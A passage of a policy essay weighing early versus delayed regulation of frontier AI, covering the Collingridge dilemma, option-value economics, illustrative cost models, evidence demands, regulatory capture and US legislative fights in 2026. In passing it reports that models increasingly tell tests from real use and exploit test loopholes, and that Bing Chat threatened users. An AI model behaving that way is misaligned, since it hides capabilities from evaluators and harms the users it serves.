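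Funding for CAISI would also help. King reports that the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029, and he wants Congress to fund the office even though the FRONTIER Act gives it no formal role. In June the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote later to provide the money.

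## When is it better to act early, and when to wait?

A government should usually act early when the harm would be hard to undo and the rule would be easy to change. It should usually wait when both conditions are reversed, provided it will learn something in the meantime. Economists developed this reasoning in the 1970s for decisions such as whether to build on wild land, and it applies fairly well to AI. Most people on both sides of the argument about early AI rules could accept it, since they mainly disagree about how likely the dangers are and how well a law written in advance would fit them.

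### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the basic problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change how it develops, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that by the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

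A technology gets harder to control over time partly because people adapt to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that groups form around a technology that they have an interest in keeping, and that these groups obstruct controls. Laws can become entrenched in the same way. Once auditors have built businesses on a rule and companies have hired staff to comply with it, some of them will defend it even if it does little good.

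Collingridge also proposed ways around the dilemma, as Genus and Stirling point out, though many people who cite it leave them out. He put little faith in better forecasts and wanted decisions that people could correct easily. He favoured keeping several technical options open and choosing those whose mistakes show up quickly and do little damage. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. Technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure tend to have high control costs. Frontier AI has most of these features, since developers train it in very large, expensive data centres.

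Collingridge also warned that forecasts can help bring about what they predict. Energy planners expected demand to grow, so they built extra power stations just in case. Consumers then used more electricity because it was available, and the forecast seemed right. He called this the "hedging circle". Something similar may happen with AI, because a forecast of very powerful AI within three years attracts the investment that makes it more likely. Legislators who plan around such a forecast should remember that the trend depends partly on choices they and others are still making.

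### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974) formalized the idea of keeping options open in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They studied choices like whether to build on wild land, where a developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it has been built on.

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam that will be worth 60. If the valley stays wild, it will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and the government will find out which in ten years. If it had to make a final choice today, it would compare 60 with an average of 50 and build the dam. If it waits, it can keep the valley when the valley is worth 100 and build the dam when it isn't, for an average of 80. The chance to decide later is therefore worth 20. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value:

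option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the later benefits of developing and preserving the land, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. Option value can't be negative, because someone who learns more can still make the same choice as before. But the government should still build the dam now if it would produce more than 20 in benefits during the ten years of waiting.

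In a 1994 book on business investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to a company deciding whether to build a factory. Even if the factory looks profitable, the company may do better to wait and see whether the price of its product falls. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories are formally equivalent. He also stressed that waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something from it, so a government that knows no more about the valley after ten years has gone without electricity for no benefit.

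This condition matters a great deal for AI because companies hold much of the evidence about their models, whereas a botanist can study a valley without the dam builder's permission. A government that waits without requiring companies to share that evidence may learn very little.

### When harm or regulation can't be undone

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, examined when a government should adopt a policy against pollution. He found two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". A rule makes companies spend money they can't get back, for example on filters for power stations, which is a reason to wait. But pollution does damage that nature repairs slowly or never, which is a reason to act now.

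In his numerical example, cutting emissions to zero costs $2 billion. The government can do it now or decide in ten years, when it will know whether each ton of pollution does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Both are equally likely. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favors acting now, for a net gain of $500 million, but it leaves out the option of deciding later.

| Case | Better choice | Advantage |
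|---|---|---|
| Nature removes 2% of the pollution each year | Wait | $87 million |
| Nature removes only 1% a year | Act now | $162 million |
| As in the top row, but the government can reverse the policy and recover 90% of its cost | Act now | $98 million |
| As in the top row, but the damage will be $0 or $40 a ton | Wait | $506 million |

*Pindyck's results for acting now compared with deciding in ten years.*

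Acting early is better when the damage is more lasting or when the government can largely reverse the policy. In the bottom row, the average damage is still $20 a ton, but greater uncertainty about it makes waiting much more attractive. The policy is no more likely to prove unnecessary, but if it does, the government will have spent $2 billion to prevent no later damage. With less uncertainty, the same spending would still have prevented damage worth $10 a ton. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to regulate early, although advocates of precaution often argue as if it were.

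That result assumes that the government can still act effectively after the bad news arrives, which may not be true with AI. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an economic model of how to govern risky research, treats research as irreversible because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. Similarly, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If such a model spreads while the government waits, a good law two years later will protect people much less.

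Climate policy has far better data than AI policy, and there the evidence seems to favour acting early. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that in realistic climate models, irreversible damage typically outweighs the benefit of waiting for information, which supports carbon taxes in the near term. No one has a comparable model of AI risk, but the climate case shows that waiting can have value and still be worse than acting early.

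Regulation can also do lasting harm. If a safety rule delays a cancer drug by a year, a later repeal won't help the patients who died waiting for it. And laws are usually harder to reverse than lawmakers expect. Utah's Digital Signature Act stayed in force for 11 years although almost nobody used it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A legislature is planning for the next five years. A dangerous AI capability has a 40% chance of arriving at the start of year 3, and otherwise it doesn't arrive in this period. Once it has arrived, each year without a law in force causes 100 units of harm. A law takes two years to pass and, once in force, causes 10 units of harm a year through compliance costs and lost innovation.

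If lawmakers wait for the capability to arrive, they can study it and write a fully effective law, which takes effect in year 5. The two unprotected years then cost society 200, and one year of the law costs 10. The expected cost is 0.4 × 210 = 84.

If they have a law in force from the start, it costs 50 over the five years whether or not the capability arrives. Because they had to guess what the danger would look like, the law prevents only a share f of the harm in years 3 and 4. They have repaired it by year 5. The expected cost is 50 + 0.4 × 200 × (1 − f), or 50 + 80(1 − f). This is below 84 if f is greater than 0.575, so the early law is the better choice if it prevents at least about 58% of the harm.

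A conditional law might cost 1 a year while its duties are dormant. It would cost 5 in total if the capability never arrived, and 32 if it did (2 for the dormant years and 30 for the active ones). The probability-weighted average is 15.8, so the expected cost including harm is 15.8 + 80(1 − f), where f is the share of expected harm the law prevents. If its trigger works, this law is better than waiting when f is greater than about 0.15.

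The results depend heavily on how likely the capability is to arrive.

| Probability of arrival | Expected cost of waiting | Share of harm a law in force now must prevent to win | Share a conditional law must prevent to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | Can't win | 34% |
| 0.2 | 42 | Can't win | 21% |
| 0.4 | 84 | 58% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 126 | 37% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 168 | 26% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 210 | 20% | 11% |

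If the probability that the capability arrives is below about 0.24, even a perfect early law is worse than waiting. So someone who thinks the danger is unlikely can oppose an early law without being careless about safety. If the capability is certain to arrive, an early law that prevents only a fifth of the harm does as well as waiting.

How easily legislators can change the law matters almost as much. If they repealed it at the start of year 3 when the capability failed to appear, they would save 30 in those futures, and the law would need to prevent only 35% of the harm instead of 58%. If they never repaired its flaws, it would have to prevent 72%. (In reality a capability that is absent in year 3 might still arrive in year 4, so a prompt repeal would carry some risk.)

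The choice also depends on how large the harm and the burden are. If the harm in each unprotected year were 1,000 instead of 100, an early law that prevented 6% of it would be better than waiting. People who fear a catastrophe are relying on something like this when they support imperfect bills. But with harm at 100 a year, even a perfect early law would be worse than waiting if its burden were more than about 17 a year, so it matters a lot whether a safety law merely adds paperwork or seriously slows useful AI.

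The conditional law looks best throughout the table because its trigger is assumed to work perfectly. Suppose instead that the trigger can fail, and that legislators would notice the failure only in time to act in year 5. If the law's safeguards would prevent 80% of the harm, the conditional law would beat an equally effective law in force from the start only if its trigger worked more than about 40% of the time. That threshold is low in this example, but it would be higher if the harm were larger or the failure went unnoticed for longer.

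### How much evidence should a government want?

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is a review of the science by more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. Its first edition (2025) described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

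The first edition suggested that early-warning systems might ease the dilemma. Some of these systems trigger safeguards only when evidence of danger appears, so a developer can release a poorly understood model. Others require the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which would keep the same model in the laboratory. Much of the argument over evidence is about whether a developer should be allowed to release a model when nobody knows if it is safe.

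*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) repeated the dilemma and reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. This makes the dilemma worse, because evidence may become harder to collect just as it becomes more important. The report makes no policy recommendations, and people have used the dilemma to support opposite conclusions.

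Dean Ball, who opposed California's SB 1047, wants a lot of evidence before the state imposes costs. In 2024 he already suspected that AI models would soon pose new biological and cyber risks. But he wrote in Hyperdimensional that he holds predictions to a higher standard for public policy than for his own life, because a policy could affect millions of people and trillions of dollars of economic activity. In the worked example, his doubt about when the threat will arrive lowers the probability of arrival, and his doubt about what form it will take lowers f, so both count against an early law.

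Ball also named in advance the reasoning abilities that would change his mind, which is unusual in policy debates. After experimenting with OpenAI's o1 for a few weeks, he concluded that it had them, and he later backed SB 53. His test was a good one because it could detect an ability that would make dangerous uses more likely before anyone was hurt.

The evidence also came just early enough to be useful. SB 53 took effect about 16 months after o1 appeared, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview three months after that. A state that had followed Ball's standard could therefore have had a transparency law in force before the first model with such serious hacking abilities. It probably wouldn't have had compulsory testing, which takes longer to set up. A legislature can safely wait for evidence only if the evidence arrives long enough before the danger for a law to be passed and take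 effect.

Ball's main reason for caution is that regulation is path dependent, meaning that early choices limit later ones. Legislators write their assumptions into law, and these often prove wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. A reader replied under his essay that inaction can lock a country into a path too. Ball expected AI politics to become coarser and more populist, so by the time experts agree on a sensible law, it may be harder to pass one. This is a strong objection, because waiting preserves options only if the legislature can still act later, and it can lose that ability for political as well as technical reasons.

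### Can a demand for evidence become a reason for delay?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demands for more evidence can delay regulation, and often have. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Industries made similar arguments about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Casper and colleagues set the tobacco testimony beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which.

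The comparison with tobacco is a little unfair. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so people who asked for more proof were dismissing existing evidence. When the members of Congress wrote their letter, nobody had similar evidence of mass casualties from AI. The ozone layer is a better comparison, because scientists predicted the damage before they detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

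The paper is stronger when it explains why the available evidence is likely to be biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about openly prejudiced statements from AI models than about subtler bias. And a good record can be misleading when a failure has never happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine successful missions when it broke apart in 1986.

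Companies may have a reason to avoid creating evidence of risks. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A company that never investigates a risk can truthfully say it has no evidence of one. Careful documentation becomes an advantage if the law requires every developer to assess and record its risks, and a court can compare one company's records with another's.

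Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. In option-value terms, process rules make it more valuable to wait on substantive ones by ensuring that the government learns something in the meantime.

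They list 15 process measures, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of these as of February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom each met one, by setting up an institute to study AI. California and New York have since made large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers widely agree, likewise concludes that reporting by frontier developers would greatly help research on shared risks.

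Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering too many models "practically negligible", since it would only mean extra paperwork for some companies. That seems right for registration, but less so for the other rules they propose. An independent risk assessment of every frontier system requires scarce experts and could delay releases. They reply that process rules are still much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that the largest developers have already promised to do many of these things voluntarily.

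Critics also fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. It may, but only if legislators conclude from it that they need them. It would be odd to call for evidence-based policy and then object to evidence because someone might act on it, and many advocates of such policy don't object. In one of the best-known calls for it, 17 researchers ask for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy, and they also wanted to investigate transparency requirements. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article didn't list. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the proposed standard could still be sensible.

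### Did Amodei change his argument?

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei defends starting with transparency. He says the Collingridge dilemma "loomed large" for AI in 2023 and 2024. Because the form of the dangers was still unclear, Anthropic supported measures that would "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on how AI affects jobs. He also concedes that it was hard to persuade policymakers to do more. He writes that these measures were not enough but seemed to be all that was possible.

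He now thinks the evidence has arrived, especially with Mythos, and wants binding tests. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. He thinks the most powerful systems may later come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and that governments might then need harsher measures. But he doesn't want to "get ahead of ourselves", and says policy should address the dangers emerging today and prepare for a faster response to new ones.

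This partly applies the 2023 argument. The tests he proposes would measure whatever a model can do, so they don't depend on a precise forecast, and the foundations would be ready before the next danger. Much of the list is also unchanged from 2023, including strong security for trained models and mandatory tests before release.

But he has revised one important part of the argument. In 2023 he asked Congress for compulsory testing because of dangers he expected within two to three years. In 2026 he says that legislation written in advance during that period ran a high risk of being ineffective, and he justifies compulsory testing by dangers that have already appeared. Designing policy for today's dangers is close to the opposite of designing it for expected capabilities. The revision does not affect the advice to build institutions and gather information early.

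Under the new position, a law could still be out of date by the time it takes effect, which is the problem the old position was meant to solve. In the same essay, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI is likely to reach what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if current trends last another year or two. If Congress had started writing a law in June 2026 for the dangers of that month and taken two years, the law would have taken effect in mid-2028. By his forecast, it might then have governed systems far more powerful than the ones he wanted to regulate like aircraft. The new position avoids this problem only if the agency has broad enough powers to adapt, or if Congress can add stricter rules much faster next time.

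Three months later, in September, Amodei (2026) went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposes principles for AI legislation and lists voluntary steps by Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argued that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace.

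A slowdown in AI development would change the choice between acting and waiting, because AI would advance less while legislators waited. How much they would gain depends on how people used the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economics paper on how to pace AI, focuses on uncertainty about how productive safety research is. A few extra months could be very valuable if researchers can make good progress with existing models, but would help much less if they can learn what they need only from more capable ones.

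The paper also distinguishes risk that accumulates with time from risk that accumulates with progress. A slowdown postpones the dangers of new models, but criminals can keep using existing ones every day, and governments would still have to deal with that misuse.

### Measures that pay off in several futures

People who disagree about the probability of a dangerous capability can sometimes agree on a policy anyway. In robust decision-making, the family of methods that Price and Riley recommended, analysts calculate how each policy in a set would perform in many possible futures. They then look for the futures in which a promising policy does badly, and try to revise the policy to do better in them.

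One common measure is regret, the difference between what a policy costs in a given future and what the best available policy would have cost there. The table below applies it to the worked example. A law that "fits" prevents 90% of the harm in years 3 and 4, and one that "misses" prevents 10%. The bottom row adds a government testing team that costs 3 a year and detects the capability even if the law's own trigger fails to.

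| Policy | No capability | Arrives, law fits | Arrives, law misses | Arrives, law fits, trigger fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 210 | 210 | 210 | 158 |
| Law in force now | 50 | 70 | 230 | 70 | 50 |
| Conditional law | 5 | 52 | 212 | 214 | 147 |
| Conditional law with government testing | 20 | 67 | 227 | 67 | 20 |

*Total cost over five years, using invented numbers. Regret is measured against the cheapest of these four policies in each future.*

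The plain conditional law is the best or nearly the best policy in three of the four futures, but it does very badly if the trigger fails. The current law's regret never exceeds 50, so a cautious legislator who doubts the trigger will work might choose it. Adding the testing team fixes the conditional law's weakness at a cost of 15. This assumes the team is good at its job, and the 90% figure is generous, but the example shows that a modest expense can be worthwhile even if it looks wasteful in most futures.

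This kind of planning is useful because experts disagree about probabilities, and it doesn't require them to agree. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) recommends that public institutions design rules they could still use in all three cases, monitor capabilities continuously and review the rules every three or six months. He acknowledges that the framework is untested. Few legislatures could review rules that often, but an agency might.

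Government testing capacity is probably the best example of a measure that is useful whether AI progress speeds up or slows down. If progress speeds up, officials will need people who can examine a new model within days. If it slows, the same people can test the AI that hospitals and tax offices already use, and can tell legislators that a stricter law isn't necessary. Casper and colleagues note that until governments can evaluate risks well, training cost and computation may be the only practical way to decide which models a law should cover. A capable testing institute would let legislators replace those crude measures with better ones. Recruiting and training its staff takes years, so a government can't wait to start until the danger is obvious.

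Better computer security has a similar advantage, because hospitals and power companies already face attacks from human criminals. They benefit from repairing old software and keeping good backups even if AI never gets better at hacking. Much of the work is slow, because an organisation may have to replace equipment that it can't switch off. Mythos gave selected defenders a head start on finding flaws, but they still had to repair those flaws.

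The case for starting early is even stronger in biology. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. He notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. A government that waits until an AI model can help make a new virus will therefore be far too late to start developing a treatment in the ordinary way. Development can be much faster in an emergency. Companies had Covid-19 vaccines ready within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, but they built on many years of earlier research.

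Protective equipment, systems that detect outbreaks early and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine would help against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents too. A government doesn't have to believe any forecast about AI to want them, though a forecast should affect how much it spends on them.

Ball favours a "no regrets" approach of this kind for the most advanced future systems. In Hyperdimensional he describes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which he worked on, as a set of measures that would be useful whatever those systems turn out to be like. Critics said the plan avoided hard trade-offs. Ball disagreed, but the critics have a point about the approach in general, because testing teams and vaccine factories use money that could be spent on other things, and they don't give anyone the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A legislature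 that wants to create that power still has to decide how much evidence it needs first.

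## Who gains and who loses when regulation looks ahead?

Large AI companies could gain from forward-looking rules if they supply the forecasts and shape the rules to suit themselves. People harmed by existing AI could lose out if lawmakers stop paying attention to them. Supporters of such rules also take a political risk, because they ask for sacrifices now for protection later, and they lose credibility if the danger arrives later than expected. The evidence for these worries is uneven. The political risk fits the events of 2026 best, since nearly all Americans wanted AI guardrails and Congress still had not passed a law on frontier models by early December.

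### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a rule or an agency comes to serve the industry it should control. A law based on forecasts is especially vulnerable to capture because the best-informed forecasters work for AI companies. These companies know what their unreleased models can do and how many chips they have ordered, but they could also exaggerate the dangers to get rules that only they can afford to follow.

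In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was answering an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building, according to 404 Media. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

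Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on a podcast he co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said on the show that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. This is hearsay, but the uneven burden of compliance costs is a better reason to suspect a motive. If tests and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take about 0.03% of revenue at a company earning $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in September 2026, and 20% at a start-up earning $100 million. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors usually pay more for a company with fewer competitors.

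Strict rules could hurt the leading companies too. In a September 2026 post linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that might "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks and Trump can't both be right about the same rule. A moderate burden might protect Anthropic from start-ups, but a government with the power to block dangerous models, which Amodei has asked for, could stop Anthropic's own releases.

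Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, instead accused technology executives of writing the laws that regulate them and funding politicians through political action committees, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). If he is right, the rules will probably be too weak. Anthropic's record gives his accusation some support. In 2024 it asked California to remove the state's power to sue before harm occurred and to give developers more time to report incidents. Those requests may have been sensible, but a company trying to use regulation to burden its rivals would be unlikely to have made them.

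### Do size exemptions solve the problem?

AI companies usually reply that the rules would cover only the largest developers. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's policy statement, calls for frontier safety requirements to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act both place heavier duties on larger companies. These limits answer most of Sacks' complaint, at least for start-ups that stay small.

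Exempting smaller companies is less help to a start-up that wants to catch up with the leaders. Khan argues that audits and pre-release evaluations still act as a "tollbooth" for companies entering the frontier tier. Suppose that duties costing $20 million a year begin at $500 million in revenue. A company that grows from $495 million to $505 million would take on $20 million in costs for $10 million in extra sales. It might decide to stay below the threshold or sell itself to a larger competitor. Legislators could reduce the sudden increase in costs by phasing in the duties or paying for a company's first evaluation.

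### Forecasts from people with less at stake

Governments can get forecasts from outside the AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a large expert panel, METR and Epoch AI measure progress, and the *International AI Safety Report* reviews the evidence. But independent forecasts can also be wrong. In Todd's scoring, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than company leaders overestimated it. A legislature that relied only on superforecasters in 2025 would probably have prepared too slowly.

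Companies have better information, so an independent panel would need access to it. A government agency could arrange this in a few steps:

1. Require developers to give the panel confidential data about unreleased models and planned computation.
2. Ask the panel and the companies the same questions, each with a date and a probability.
3. Publish the forecasts, apart from details that would help competitors or attackers.
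4. Score everyone when the date arrives, and give more weight to those who did well.

Panel members would have to disclose any shares in AI companies. The agency's own staff would also need to choose the questions, because a company could choose ones that steered the panel toward dangers that suited it. Khan has a similar worry about OpenAI's proposed federal framework, under which CAISI, the federal testing office, would develop some of its measurements with the companies it measures. Khan accepts that the government doesn't yet have the access and expertise to do this work alone, but thinks it could acquire them.

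California has started to develop independent assessors. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The assessors would examine existing models, but their results would also give forecasters better data than companies' announcements do.

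### Do future dangers crowd out present ones?

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on imagined future systems and ignored companies' current practices, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Critics suspected that companies preferred to discuss distant catastrophes because doing so did not expose them to lawsuits.

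In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim through three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants different portrayals of AI's risks and measured what worried them. People's concern about current problems stayed high even after they had read dramatic warnings, according to a summary by DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. Hoes concluded in a university release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

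This is good evidence about public concern, but the critics were also worried about legislators' time and public money. People can worry about two issues at once much more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both. Nobody seems to have measured crowding out in a legislature, and the examples are mixed. California's legislature passed SB 813 and AB 1405 in the same session as a bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. In Europe, the duties on powerful general-purpose models applied on time while those on hiring and credit software were delayed, but mostly for lack of standards and national authorities.

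Federal law could harm people more directly by cancelling state protections. Khan says OpenAI's framework defines safety as preventing catastrophes and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. Khan calls this choice defensible, because catastrophes do the most damage, but also convenient, because most of the rules that AI companies must pay to comply with address ordinary harms. If Congress adopted a narrow federal standard and a broad ban on state AI laws, people could lose existing protections in exchange for protection from disasters that might never happen. Congress can avoid this by limiting the ban to state laws about the catastrophic risks that the federal standard covers.

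### When a warning is late

Leicht, who argued in December 2024 that safety advocates had pushed for binding rules too early, warned of a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. Policy organisations usually say that a danger is unlikely but worth preparing for. But after a few hurried meetings and some press coverage, politicians remember the frightening scenario and forget the caveat. When the scenario doesn't happen, they may disbelieve the next warning, even if the evidence is better.

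His example was AI that helps people make pathogens. Advocates emphasised it because it made an abstract problem easy to picture, and some decision-makers concluded that it was much more urgent than it was. Later studies suggested that the biological risk from existing AI was limited, and he thought this damaged the advocates' credibility.

The events of 2026 only partly support his argument. Two years after his essay, nobody has publicly shown that an AI model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, so an advocate who told politicians to expect that danger by 2026 would have to explain the lack of evidence. But Claude Mythos Preview made the general warning about dangerous capabilities much harder to dismiss. That September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of existential risks, and Solender reported that several new bipartisan efforts to regulate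 AI began within a week. Trump still called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, though nobody can tell how much past warnings had hurt the case for regulation.

The public seems to distrust the leaders of AI companies more than it distrusts their warnings. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by Newsweek, 74% of Americans said they didn't trust them, but 91% thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI.

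Advocates could lose less when a predicted danger arrives late if they described several dangers with probabilities instead of one vivid scenario. Suppose there are five dangers, each with a 20% chance of appearing within three years. A warning that a particular one will appear in that time will be wrong four times out of five, even if the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The broader warning is more likely to come true, and it also suits forecasters better, since they have been poor at predicting which danger comes first. But it is less memorable, which is why advocates chose pathogens.

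### Institutions first, or laws while there is a chance?

Leicht's point that such laws impose costs early and bring benefits late also helps explain why coalitions for them are weak. A company notices new paperwork at once and can hire lobbyists to fight it. People who are spared an attack in 2028 will never know the law protected them, so they won't lobby for it. He also thought safety advocates had inherited their allies' opponents. In Europe they joined a broad coalition to save the AI Act, and in California the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for SB 1047 let opponents portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI for the union's own reasons.

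Leicht would have used the attention that followed ChatGPT to build and protect AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. A new institute places little burden on companies, so few of them oppose it. As its staff gain expertise and a reputation, politicians become more likely to listen when it recommends a law. The American institute survived Trump's return to office, though with a new name, CAISI, and a changed mission. That supports Leicht's view that such bodies are easier to defend than regulations. But an institute that can't block a release still needs a legislature to act on its advice.

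The main counter-argument is that political opportunities to regulate don't last. In 2023 the heads of AI companies were asking Congress for regulation. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described how, by March 2025, their message had shifted from warning of dangers to promising growth and victory over China. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was still in charge of its policy work on 9 September 2026, when he called for compulsory national safety rules and wrote that the "greater risk now is waiting too long". He acknowledged that OpenAI had changed its mind about some state bills after a recent jump in AI capabilities.

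Lehane said the policy window was open "for now". A week later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged it "essentially shut" until after the November elections.

An opening this short favours people who already have a bill. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired Amodei's 2023 hearing, asked for a vote on their existing bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte promoted their FRONTIER Act. So a failed or stalled bill can still be useful, as SB 1047 was in preparing the way for SB 53. A good institute could help by drafting rules and building tests before the next opening, but legislators would still have to use them quickly.

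### Congress in 2026

In June 2026 Democrats in Congress were split between members who wanted a compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping rules, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). A leading House Democrat undercut the draft Trahan had written with Obernolte.

Pressure rose sharply in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. LaCasse reported that, according to sources who spoke to the news site Semafor, his resignation was the main motive for a new bill by Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have created a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI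 laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The negotiators soon disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that a committee could consider the bill only in the session after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, sought a smaller measure, a compulsory "kill switch" that companies would control. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably for the rest of the year.

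According to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, the election gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. NPR had reported in September that Democrats seemed ready to delay because they expected to win at least one chamber. But Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as a chance for light rules that both parties can accept. Supporters of compulsory testing are likely to see it as the main obstacle.

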